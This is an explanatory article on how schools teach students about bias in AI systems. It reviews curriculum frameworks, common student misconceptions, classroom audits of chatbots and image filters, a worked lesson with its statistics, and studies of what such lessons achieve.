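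Some educators therefore prefer the term "critical data literacy". eSchool News' *Why critical data literacy belongs in every K–12 classroom* defines it as the ability to "understand, question, and evaluate the ethics of complex systems" using data. The article is an opinion piece by an advocate of one school programme. The writer, who used to lead an AI team at Amazon, recalls that some of the most technically able candidates struggled with real-world problems. This is one manager's impression, but the definition is useful because it makes evidence part of the skill.

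### What the frameworks cover

Four international or American frameworks set out what school students should learn about AI, and they are at different stages. UNESCO launched its competency framework for students in 2024 as a guide for governments. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft of their AI Literacy Framework (AILit) in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

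The OECD also runs PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, and will add a test of media and AI literacy in 2029. ACER, the Australian organisation in charge of that round, says it will cover more than 90 countries and economies. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans. It is a first draft, and its descriptions of low, intermediate and high performance will change after a pilot and a field trial. The fourth framework comes from AI4K12, an American initiative that writes guidelines for teaching AI from kindergarten to the end of high school. AI4K12 released its chart on AI and society, *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022), for public comment, and its *Big Idea 5* web page still offered the chart as a draft in August 2026.

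| Framework | Status in late 2026 | Relevant competence |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Published in 2024 | "Ethics of AI", one of four core competencies |
| AILit | Final since June 2026 | "Explain how AI could be used to amplify societal biases" |
| PISA 2029 | First draft | "critically assess the purpose, bias, relevance, and credibility" of media content made by people or AI |
| AI4K12 | Draft since December 2022 | "Explain how use of AI systems has led to disparate impacts on different groups" (ages 14 to 18) |

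UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* lists ethics as a separate competency, next to a "human-centred mindset", which means that students understand and assert their agency in relation to AI. The OECD and the Commission instead spread ethical questions across all 19 of their competences, so that a teacher of any subject might raise them.

The AILit Framework describes its competence on bias at three levels. At the basic level, learners know that training data can contain biases and that people can pass these on when they design, develop or use a system. At the intermediate level, they can explain how biased data or design choices lead to unfair results for certain groups. At the advanced level, they analyse how companies and institutions build systems to serve particular interests. These levels cover most of the ways bias gets into a system. According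 to the background notes, people can increase or reduce bias "accidentally or deliberately".

However, the same note begins with "Bias inherently exists in AI systems". That is true of inductive bias, but the evidence on social bias shows only that many systems have it. The PISA draft similarly lists as a "big idea" that AI systems "encode and amplify biases present in their training data and design choices", but a system can also copy a bias without amplifying it, or reduce it. Teachers who repeat either sentence unchanged will be claiming more than researchers have found.

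PISA will also test a narrower kind of understanding than the other frameworks, because its subject is media. Students will judge material like news articles, search results and chatbot answers. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recommend spending a quarter of the testing time on analysis and evaluation, and bias is only one part of that. A student could do well without having thought about software that selects patients or job applicants, where bias denies people treatment or work.

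AI4K12 gives the most detailed guidance for each age group. Children of about five to eight learn that a computer's decision can work for most people and still harm others. From eight to eleven, they learn that a system can work differently for different groups, such as speech recognition that is less accurate for some accents. From eleven to fourteen, they study how designers trade off conflicting goals and values. The example for the oldest students is software that uses past medical spending to estimate how ill patients are.

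This example is well chosen, but the chart gives unequal health coverage as the cause, even though all the patients in the hospital study were insured. The chart also defines fairness for the oldest students as "treating people equally". That definition doesn't help with the COMPAS dispute, where two kinds of equality conflicted.

American teachers also have new national computer science standards, which the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) released on 14 July 2026, according to SDCOE's *CSTA Computer Science Standards 2026 Released at July National Conference* (2026). CSTA's *Artificial Intelligence Design Brief* (2026), which advised the standards' writers, recommended that middle-school students explain how people's goals and values influence the design of AI and how AI can show bias towards different cultures.

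### Five misconceptions

Research gives only a rough idea of which misconceptions students have about AI bias at each age. In *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, Moss (2023) studied lessons for 36 third and fourth graders, who are usually eight to ten years old. He found that understanding bias in general, along with some basic computer science, can help pupils understand algorithmic bias, so the idea of bias itself may be the first obstacle at that age. The teenagers in Tanksley's course state mistaken beliefs about AI most clearly. Other misconceptions are easier to find among adults, but students can pick them up from adults.

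**"Computers are objective."** Mychal, one of Tanksley's students, said that young people who come across something racist online tend to think, "Oh, okay, it's just technology". The AILit Framework lists "AI is always correct" as a common myth for students to correct, and the Pew survey found a related belief among many adults. A program does usually apply its rule more consistently than a tired recruiter would, but the rule itself can be unfair, as alphabetical order was to the Toronto pupils whose surnames began with Z.

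**An AI system can be biased even when it works as intended.** The hospital software, for example, predicted costs just as its makers intended. Sometimes bias does come from a malfunction, as with a faulty random-number generator, so students need to ask both what a system is for and whether it works.

**"More data will fix it."** More data can help when a system has seen too few examples from some group. It doesn't help when the system is answering the wrong question. One of the AILit classroom scenarios has students vote on a class pet and compare the result with larger surveys. Suppose 60% of the pupils in a large school district want a dog, and 5% are allergic to dogs. For a random sample of *n* pupils, the margin of error on the 60% is about

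1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

which is 17.5 percentage points for 30 pupils and 3.9 points for 600. The larger survey gives a much more reliable estimate of how many pupils want a dog. But if it asks only for their favourite animal, it will recommend a dog however many pupils reply. To protect those with allergies, the district would have to ask a different question, or rule out any animal that makes pupils ill.

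**"A programmer must have intended it."** Tiana, another of Tanksley's students, wrote that AI is racist because it is "coded with the biases of the programmer", and that "humans are 100% in control of how the AI operates". She found this reassuring, but a learning system can pick up biases that no programmer intended. Amazon's recruiting tool marked down the word "women's" without anyone telling it to.

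Tiana may have got the idea from a course exercise in which students wrote down stereotypes they had experienced as "if/then" rules. A person writes each rule in a program of that kind, but nobody sets the weights of a trained system by hand. AI4K12 could encourage the same mistake when it tells middle-school students that the behaviour of AI systems "is determined by the choices of the designers". It would be more accurate to teach that designers are responsible for checking a system's effects, including unintended ones.

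**Biased AI systems can still be useful.** A chatbot that makes nearly every bear male can still explain fractions correctly. How much a bias matters depends on the task and on what people would use instead. Students who stop believing that computers are objective could conclude that AI output is worthless. The AILit Framework has a separate competence for deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. Making that decision each time is a better habit than trusting or dismissing all AI output.

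Students can learn about bias and still be willing to use AI. Kianna's teacher had falsely accused her of cheating several times before ChatGPT existed, and she had avoided an AI feature in her Mandarin course for fear of another accusation. After Tanksley's course, she was more willing to use it and saw it as "more of a tool rather than something that would harm me".

### Technical, media-literacy and justice-centred teaching

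Teachers approach bias in three main ways, although many courses combine them. In the technical approach, students learn how a system turns examples into predictions, and may build a simple one themselves. AI4K12, for instance, has students write a "model card", a short description of a model's purpose, training data, accuracy and limits. The technical approach is the most direct way to correct the belief that programmers write every bias into a system. But students may come to see bias as a technical problem to be solved with better data, and never ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

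The media-literacy approach treats AI output as something people made for a purpose, like a newspaper or an advertisement. Jennifer Higgs and three schoolteachers studied an English class that watched the documentary *Coded Bias* and discussed it in small groups. UC Davis reports that students recalled sharing their fingerprints so that friends could unlock their phones, which had seemed harmless, and began to question why companies market such technology as a convenience. English teachers can teach this way without learning to program, but students who analyse AI only as a text may not learn enough about training data to tell where a bias came from. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues argue more generally that media literacy without knowledge of AI leaves out how AI systems select and generate content, while AI literacy alone can become too technical and neglect its social context.

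Moss tried to avoid both weaknesses by combining computer science with an existing framework for critical media literacy. He considers the combination promising even for eight-year-olds, but one obstacle in his study was the teacher's lack of experience with computer science.

Justice-centred teaching starts from the people whom a system may harm. Tanksley's five-week course, "Race, Abolition and Artificial Intelligence", was compulsory in a residential programme that prepares students of colour for college. The 40 students came from 13 schools and took the course in three cohorts. Tanksley wanted them to learn to recognise and resist racism in AI systems and to imagine better ones. She interviewed each student for about an hour afterwards and analysed their weekly journals and final presentations.

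The students raised concerns that a technical lesson could easily miss. When they read about plans to put robots in urban classrooms to support overworked teachers, Amari asked whether schools could use the money to pay teachers more. Nia pointed out that her school threatened to suspend or expel students for using ChatGPT while her district was introducing its own chatbot. She also criticised safety software that flags things black or LGBTQ+ students do and can bring a police officer to the classroom.

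One group designed an AI system that would flag racist, ableist or homophobic behaviour by teachers. Tanksley presents this as an example of students reimagining technology to serve justice. But the system could go wrong in much the same way as the software that Nia criticised. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of every 10,000 exchanges between teachers and students are discriminatory, and the system catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would then flag 45 discriminatory exchanges and 398 innocent ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Students need some technical knowledge to see this problem, however strong the case for protecting them from discrimination.

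The study is good evidence of what these students took from the course, but weaker evidence that the course made them better at judging AI systems. Tanksley taught the students, interviewed them herself and searched their answers for signs of the abilities she had hoped to teach. The study had no comparison group and did not require the students to test an unfamiliar system for bias.

### Does the lesson hand students its conclusion?

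A parent or politician might object that a course built on "AI is not neutral" teaches an opinion as a fact. Tanksley's course gives this objection some support. It treated anti-blackness as "the organizing logic and default setting" of AI, so students started from that claim instead of investigating it. Students who expect to find bias everywhere can misjudge a system as badly as students who never expect it. Tiana said that students left able to identify anti-blackness in technology "almost immediately". That speed is a reason for doubt, since researchers who audit a single hiring model may compare thousands of pairs of applicants before they draw a conclusion.

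Tanksley could reply that schools already teach a conclusion by using AI as if it were neutral and punishing students who question how fairly it treats them. Nia said that schools had been "teaching us to think that we're being dramatic about racism". A course that believes such students may be the first to do so, and asking them to prove again that racism exists could feel like another dismissal. This is a serious argument for letting students' experiences determine which systems they study, but it doesn't justify deciding in advance what they will find.

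Higgs and her colleagues reply more generally that the classroom should be "a site of collective inquiry" and that its value does not lie in teaching definitive answers. This answers the objection only if students could reach a different conclusion. A class that watches one documentary about harmful systems will probably agree with it, however open the discussion afterward.

Students can test a claim of bias in a way that could prove it wrong. Amari concluded that Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, is "inherently racist" because of the words and phrases it suggested changing. His class could give the program 40 sentences in African American English, 40 in another non-standard dialect, such as Appalachian English, and 40 in standard English, all with the same meanings. If it changed 30, 29 and 3 of them, respectively, it would be imposing standard English on everyone, which burdens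 many black writers but doesn't single them out. If it changed 30, 12 and 3, it would be treating African American English worse than another dialect. Students would still have to discuss whether either result is unfair, which might depend on whether the writer had asked for standard English.

The choice of cases matters as much as the method. Students should see some systems that treated people unfairly and some that might treat them more fairly than human judges do, such as the bail algorithm that researchers compared with American judges. They should also see results that contradict what they expect, such as the finding that some recent chat models slightly favoured black applicants, and at least one dispute that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the one over COMPAS. Teachers should also distinguish the claim that every system depends on value judgments from the claim that a particular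 system is unfair.

The racial gap in the hospital software is well established, and a teacher who presented it as one opinion among several would mislead the class. How far such findings extend to other systems and what people should do about them are still open questions.

Some of Tanksley's students already came close to working this way. Kianna worried that classroom robots would punish black students more severely because the data they learned from would over-represent those students as "bad kids". She gave a cause and predicted an effect, so a class could test her prediction by describing the same misbehaviour to an AI system under different students' names. If the system gave equal punishments, she would have been wrong about that system, though she could still be right about the school records.

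## How to teach AI bias, and what the classroom evidence shows

To test a prediction like Kianna's, students need a way to collect evidence. Teachers mostly have them train a small classifier on lopsided data, discuss a documented case, or audit a live system. Each method can also give students a false idea that the teacher has to correct.

### Training a classifier on lopsided data

Teachable Machine, a free Google program, learns to sort pictures into categories from examples that students supply. In Day of AI's *AI Foundations for Middle Grades*, a unit of two to three hours, students use Teachable Machine to train and test their own models, then discuss bias and fairness.

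A teacher could start with 45 photos of dogs and five of black cats. Students train a program to tell dogs from cats, then test it on ten new photos of black cats and ten of orange cats. Suppose it recognises nine of the black cats but only three of the orange ones. The students add twenty other photos of orange cats, train the program again, and repeat the same test. Now it recognises nine of each. (These results are invented.) Students need to keep the test photos out of the training set, because a program can do well on photos it has already seen without having learned much about cats.

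The exercise shows that a system can fail a group missing from its data, even though nobody wrote a rule against orange cats. This makes it a good counterexample to the belief that a programmer must have intended every bias.

But it can strengthen the belief that more data will fix any bias, because more data fixed this one. A second round can correct this. One student labels 60 photos of desks "hard-working owner" or "lazy owner", and calls every cluttered desk lazy. A program trained on these labels will copy that student's opinion, and 600 more labels from the same student will make it copy the opinion more reliably. To improve the result, the class has to ask whether anyone should judge people by their desks.

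### Discussing a documented case

Examples about orange cats don't show students how bias can affect people's jobs, so students also need cases that involve people and institutions. *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* (2026) describes a class about Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. Students worked with artificial data, looked for the bias themselves and compared ways of reducing it. Such a case can teach students that accurate records of past decisions may still lead to unfair results.

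A case can also leave students more certain than the evidence allows. They may come away thinking that the tool copied prejudiced recruiters, which the Reuters report did not establish. Details also change in the retelling. The summary of the case study says that the model learned from "historical employee data", while Reuters described résumés from applicants. A teacher can have students sort statements about the case into three columns:

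| Reported | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marked down the word "women's" | The recruiters were prejudiced | What share of female applicants Amazon had hired |

Although famous cases show students how AI systems can go wrong, they also give a poor idea of how common bias is, because they became famous when somebody found a bias.

### Auditing a live system

Yasmin Kafai, who studies learning at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues have adapted algorithm audits for teenagers. Students vary a system's inputs and compare its outputs, so they don't need access to its code or training data. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, by Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, divides the work as follows, with times from a summer workshop for 14- and 15-year-olds.

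| Step | Time | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 1.5 hours | Play with the system, notice something odd and turn it into a claim |
| Choose inputs | 2 hours | Collect at least 30 pictures and arrange them on a grid by two features |
| Run the tests | 2 hours | Record each input next to its output |
| Analyse the results | 1 hour | Describe the changes and calculate percentages |
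| Report | 1 hour | Present the findings to a chosen audience |

Two of the teenagers, Ishmael and Ziyi (not their real names), audited a TikTok filter that other participants had designed to give people red hair and red clothes. After trying it on a few pictures, they suspected that it turned everyone into a woman. To test this, they chose 33 pictures of people who varied in gender, hair length and skin tone. Every output looked female. Their notes describe the people in the original pictures as 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%, so either some people were counted in two categories or somebody miscounted. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion, but a teacher should have students check their totals.

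A good comparison changes one input and keeps everything else the same. In a later audit, a boy called Kayden gave TikTok's image model the same photo of a black woman with two different prompts. "Tennis player" produced a white woman, and "basketball player" produced a black man. The difference came from the prompt or from chance, because image generators can give different results for identical requests. Students have to repeat each test to find out which. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), teenagers compared pictures for pairs of prompts, with examples such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". The word "bow" can mean a weapon or a ribbon, so if a generator draws archers for one prompt and ribbons for the other, its output reflects an assumption about gender.

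Students need to agree on what to count before they start. In *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a girl named Selena objected to counting faces that looked older because "what 'older' means is kind of subjective", and her group counted wrinkles and grey hair instead. The researchers had similar trouble when they analysed the same pictures. When they judged whether the model had changed someone's skin tone or exaggerated their gender, they agreed on only about half of the pictures. Agreement rose to over 80% when they asked instead whether the person now appeared to be of a different race or gender. Concrete features are easier to count, but they can leave out people who should be included, as when a group counts men by their beards and overlooks those who are clean-shaven.

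Students then have to judge whether the pattern is unfair. A company might defend a model that draws most carpenters as men by pointing out that most carpenters are men. That defence doesn't work for a filter that restyles a photo of a particular person, because a woman who asks to see herself as a carpenter should not get a picture of a man.

The report should go to somebody who can use it, such as the developer or other users. Solyst and colleagues recall that British teenagers protested in 2020 against an algorithm that gave unfairly low grades to poorer students, and the government stopped using it.

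An audit shows students that they don't have to be engineers to investigate AI, but it can also leave them thinking they have found the cause of a bias. Kayden's test, for example, could not show whether the association between basketball and black men came from the training pictures, the developer's feedback or hidden instructions.

Students may also assume that every audit ought to find something. Kafai and Ottina, a teacher who helped develop the lessons, begin their case for teaching audits with "AI is not a neutral tool" and refer to its "baked-in biases". A class that hears this first knows which result the teacher expects. In advice published by Penn GSE, the university's education school, Kafai recommends giving younger students a data set with planted biases, so that the teacher knows what they should find. A teacher could give half the groups a set with no planted bias, without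 saying which groups have it, so that "We found no difference" is sometimes the right answer.

*K-12 AI Auditing Lessons* (Butapetch, Fields and colleagues, 2025) provides a free, ready-made course in four parts that takes about two weeks of class time. Teachers with less time can leave out one of the last two parts. The course requires no programming, according to Penn GSE (2025).

### A worked lesson with a talking bear

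The animal stories, in which chatbots included almost no female characters, make a good first audit because the subject is harmless and students can write animal stories themselves.

1. Without mentioning gender, the teacher asks everyone to finish a story by hand in no more than three sentences. It begins with a bear saying "I must go to the river". Students hand in their stories without names.
2. The teacher explains that the class will check whether the bears are female or male. Students write down a hypothesis, such as "The chatbot will make the bear male more often than female".
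3. Each student gives the chatbot the same instructions four times and saves the replies. They start a new chat each time and switch off any memory feature, so that one story doesn't influence the next.
4. The class agrees on rules for sorting the stories. "She" or "mother bear" counts as female, and "he" or "father bear" as male. "It", "they" or no pronoun counts as neutral. Two students sort each story separately and discuss any disagreement.
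5. The class counts the results.

The students write first because they might otherwise imitate the chatbot. They also shouldn't know yet that the lesson is about gender, since that might lead them to write about a female bear.

Suppose the results are as follows. (They are invented, but similar to what researchers have found.)

| | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 students' stories | 3 (12%) | 9 (36%) | 13 (52%) |
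| 100 chatbot stories | 2 (2%) | 40 (40%) | 58 (58%) |

If the class ran the prompt another hundred times, it would get slightly different numbers. A simple estimate of how much a percentage can vary by chance is

margin of error ≈ 1/√n

where *n* is the number of stories. This gives 1/10, or 10 percentage points, for the chatbot's 100 stories and 1/5, or 20 points, for the students' 25. The rule is a shortcut for the usual 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when the share *p* is one half. At that point it equals 0.98/√n.

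The chatbot wrote about a female bear in 2% of its stories and the students in 12% of theirs. When students compare two percentages, chance can affect both, so they have to combine the margins:

√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22 points

The gap is only 10 points, so the class can't conclude that the chatbot is more lopsided than the students. The shortcut overstates the margin for shares close to zero, but the full formula still gives a margin of about 13 points.

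The chatbot's stories alone give firmer evidence of a preference for male bears. Of the 42 bears that had a gender, two were female, or about 5%. If the chatbot made bears female and male equally often, the long-run share would be 50%. The margin is 1/√42, or about 15 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. For the students, three of 12 bears were female, or 25%, with a margin of 29 points, so their preference for male bears could be chance.

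The class can therefore conclude that this chatbot, given this prompt on this day, strongly favoured male bears over female ones. It cannot conclude that other chatbots do the same, that this one treats cats the same way, or that it amplified a bias in its training text, which nobody in the class has seen. The 25 stories also don't show how people in general write, because the margin of error accounts for chance but not for ways the class may be unusual.

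Many teachers will get a result like this, because people in the earlier survey wrote about a female animal only 13% of the time, which is about three stories in a class of 25. To find out whether the chatbot really differs from students, several classes could combine their results. Six classes would have 150 student stories and 600 chatbot stories, for which the shortcut gives a margin of about 9 points, just small enough to detect a gap of 10.

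Kafai says small data sets are fine for students because researchers who repeated such analyses on a larger scale reached the same conclusions. Small data sets work when a difference is large. But the racial gap that researchers found in GPT-3.5's hiring choices was only 2.12 percentage points, and a class with 100 replies would almost certainly have missed it.

The class can then discuss whether the result is unfair. One student may want equal numbers of female and male bears, another may want every bear to be "it", and a third may see no harm in a male bear as long as frogs are sometimes female. More counting won't settle this, but it could answer some related questions. For example, the class could replace the bear with a cat in half of the 100 requests. The difference between the two sets of 50 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

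Kafai also warns that AI systems change often, so next year's class may get different results. A teacher who saves the 100 stories can use them again and have students compare them with new ones.

### Privacy, age limits and stereotypes about people in the room

Many AI services have a minimum age. Solyst and colleagues accepted nobody under 13 because that was the minimum age for the systems they had chosen. Teachers should check the current rules for each service, including whether students need a parent's permission. For younger students, a teacher can run the prompts and print the replies.

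The researchers and a science centre set up the phones, computers and private accounts used in the TikTok audit, and adults were present whenever participants used them. Solyst and colleagues told participants not to enter personal information or prompts that would be unsuitable at school. Students will still be tempted to do so. Kayden, for example, interrupted his testing to type in his own full name followed by "at work", to see what the model would produce. A list of invented names would give students a safer way to satisfy the same curiosity. For the classifier exercise, students can use pictures of cats or desks instead of uploading anyone's face.

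Students also have to talk about stereotypes without insulting each other. When the teenagers were choosing occupations to test, Kalem suggested "chef", saying that chefs are usually white and European. Ishmael told him that this was "just racism". Kalem explained that he thought they were supposed to find stereotypes and test whether the system used them. A teacher can prevent some of these misunderstandings by having students say "the system might assume that chefs are white" instead of "chefs are white".

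Some material may hurt students even when everyone handles it carefully. Solyst and colleagues' lesson included a search engine's suggestions for completing "why are asian", and four of the 17 participants were Asian. Teachers should preview such outputs and consider whether a less painful example would teach the same thing. No student should have to speak for a whole group, but students may want to use what they know. Kalem suggested testing "nurse" because his mother and all her friends were nurses and black women, which gave the group a hypothesis that an outsider might not have thought of.

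Some students may not want to use a chatbot. *AI Ain't Neutral* (Burns, 2026) describes a course at Texas Tech University in which students with personal or moral objections could take part through group work and discussion. In the bear lesson, such a student could sort stories that others have collected.

### What students learned from audits

The TikTok audit is the most thorough test of whether teenagers can do this work. Morales-Navarro and colleagues worked with 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 for 28 hours over two weeks. In the second week, the group tried four prompts for each of 25 occupations on 12 photos, for a total of 1,200 tests. Small groups then analysed the results for 13 of the occupations, and the researchers separately analysed all 25.

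| | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked male | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers who looked male | 96% | 96% |
| Fast food workers who looked female | 80% | 75% |

Five of the six groups of teenagers also noticed changes in age, such as wrinkles added to presidents, which they had not set out to test. The researchers found that the model had changed signs of age in 47% of the pictures but race in only 13%. They knew of no earlier audit of images that had studied age.

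This is good evidence that teenagers can reach sound conclusions with enough help. The researchers supplied the photos and the recording sheet and proposed the final wording of the hypothesis. They checked the teenagers' conclusions against the same 1,200 pictures, so the agreement shows that the teenagers counted well but doesn't show that the model would behave the same way with other photos. All the participants belonged to a four-year after-school science programme and had already practised auditing, so an ordinary class might need more time or help.

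The study didn't test what the participants had learned. Morales-Navarro (2024) comes closer, with interviews before and after a two-week workshop in which 13 people of the same age built machine-learning applications and audited each other's. Afterwards, all of them could identify biases in the examples the researchers gave them and suggest what might be wrong with the data or the design. Without a comparison group, it's hard to know how much of this came from auditing and how much from building an application or from doing the interview a second time.

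Solyst and colleagues ran two-hour workshops in which 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried to make an image generator, an image search and a search bar produce something wrong or harmful. The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again, this time with more developed ideas about what to test. Practice from the first attempt also helped, and 15 of the 17 already had some experience with computing.

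### What students learned from courses

The class on Amazon's recruiting tool had 37 graduate students, 16 from an ethics course and 21 from a machine-learning course. They answered the same 13 survey questions before and after, using a rating scale. The researchers reported the improvement as a normalised gain, which compares the actual increase with the largest increase possible:

gain = (after − before) / (maximum − before)

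An average that rose from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale would have a gain of 50%, because it rose by half of the possible increase. The gain was 65.3% for recognising bias in training data, 50.4% for interpreting a model's results, 45.0% for evaluating ways to reduce bias, and 50.5% for reflecting on ethics.

These are large improvements, but the survey measured agreement with statements, which is closer to confidence than to skill. A student who feels much better at recognising bias may not find it in a new data set. The students also knew what the class had been about when they answered the second time. *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* reports a higher gain for the machine-learning students (55%) than for the ethics students (45%), but the machine-learning students started lower, at 2.69 compared with 3.38. If the scale ended at 5, both groups finished at about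 4.

Burns taught 18 first-year honours students, more than half of whom were studying engineering or hoped to. The students compared chatbots, examined AI features in library databases and discussed bias in training data, along with privacy, copyright and the effects of data centres. In nearly every class, Burns asked which biases might be involved and whom they could harm. She considers the course successful but acknowledges that her evidence is anecdotal. She gave no test or survey of her own before or after the course, and only half the students filled in the university's evaluation. Her paper is useful to teachers as a description of activities, but it doesn't show what effect the course had.

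*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed far more students, asking 205 about their knowledge of AI, including bias, before a one-off workshop and 163 afterwards. These results are also self-reported, and the average could rise even if nobody learned anything, if the 42 missing responses would mostly have come from students with little interest in AI.

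### Studies with a comparison group

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, show why a comparison group matters. They randomly assigned 605 American adults to three groups. One group used an interactive online article on bias, fairness or language models that let them change settings and watch the results. Another read the same explanations as a PDF, and the third had no lesson. Before and after, everyone answered multiple-choice questions about realistic situations, such as a company using AI to screen résumés. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on two of the four topics.

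| | Interactive: before | Interactive: after | No lesson: before | No lesson: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How data sets reflect their makers' choices | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Diversity | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On the first topic, people who used the interactive article improved by 0.14, while people who had no lesson between the tests improved by 0.12. Practice or easier questions on the later test may explain this. After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the interactive article and either the PDF or no lesson. On the topic of language models, some scores fell in all three groups.

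The researchers nevertheless conclude that the interactive articles work, mainly because scores rose within that group. The comparison between groups is a better test, and it doesn't settle whether they work. The articles may have a small effect that the study couldn't detect, and a tutorial that some people finished in minutes is a much weaker form of teaching than two weeks of auditing. But if the study had included only the interactive group, the articles would have looked clearly effective. The gains in the Amazon class could be misleading in the same way.

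*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students in grades 8 and 9 who had attended a short workshop on AI with students who had not. The workshop students managed their use of a chatbot better in science tasks. The main results come from observing what students did, although they also filled in questionnaires about themselves. The study included 76 students from the workshop and 40 others, but the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students, about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. The result is encouraging for short lessons, but the tasks did not cover social bias.

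None of the studies of lessons on social bias described here tested students again months later, so we don't know whether students remembered what they learned.

Teachers need preparation too. *You Can Actually Do Something* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that fewer than half of American computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI, and that teachers worry about saying something wrong when they discuss its ethics. The researchers interviewed five experienced teachers before and after a year in which the teachers helped design the audit lessons and taught them. At first the teachers mostly gave examples from the news, such as face recognition at airports. A year later, they talked more about systems in their own lives, such as those that sell concert tickets, and about what people could do. These teachers had worked with the researchers for years, attended a week-long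 workshop before teaching the lessons, and were paid for their time. Teachers who use the lessons without this support may get less out of them.

### Does knowing about bias change what people do?

In the 2025 hiring experiment, people chose applicants with advice from a biased system. Wilson and colleagues also asked participants whether they had heard or read about the use of AI in hiring, and about half said they knew a little. Neither participants' answers nor their experience of hiring or managing people helped predict whom they chose.

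Doubting the advice didn't fully protect participants either. Among those who rated it as poor, advice severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the probability of choosing mostly white candidates by 44.6 percentage points, compared with no advice. Apparently, people can distrust a system and still follow its advice when choosing between applicants who seem equally good.

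This doesn't show that teaching fails, because nobody in the experiment took a course, and having read about AI in hiring is very different from having audited a system. The analysis was also exploratory. Wilson and colleagues recommend better AI education, partly because participants' opinions of the advice were related to how they used it, though not in a simple way. They also cite a 2024 study in which people received advice that favoured German or Turkish candidates and relied on it less once they noticed the bias.

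The findings suggest that lessons should include biases that people don't expect, because participants who thought the advice unimportant resisted it mainly when it matched a familiar stereotype. A class that has studied only systems that favour men and white people might also miss one that does the opposite.

Burns's course gives a small example of how students can learn about a product's problems and still use it. Her students discussed copyright lawsuits against the search company Perplexity and its privacy problems. A few later said they had started using Perplexity more and had given up Google. They may have weighed the objections and decided that the product's benefits outweighed them, or they may simply have liked it. A test of what they knew about the lawsuits would not have shown which.

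A better study would observe students' decisions. Researchers could randomly assign school classes to an auditing course or to their usual lessons. Three months later, every student would choose between equally qualified applicants, with advice from either a biased AI system or an even-handed one. If the course worked, its students would follow the biased advice less than other students, but would still use the even-handed advice. Students who had only learned to distrust AI would reject either kind. With 200 students in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be roughly 10 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because students in the same class tend to resemble one another.
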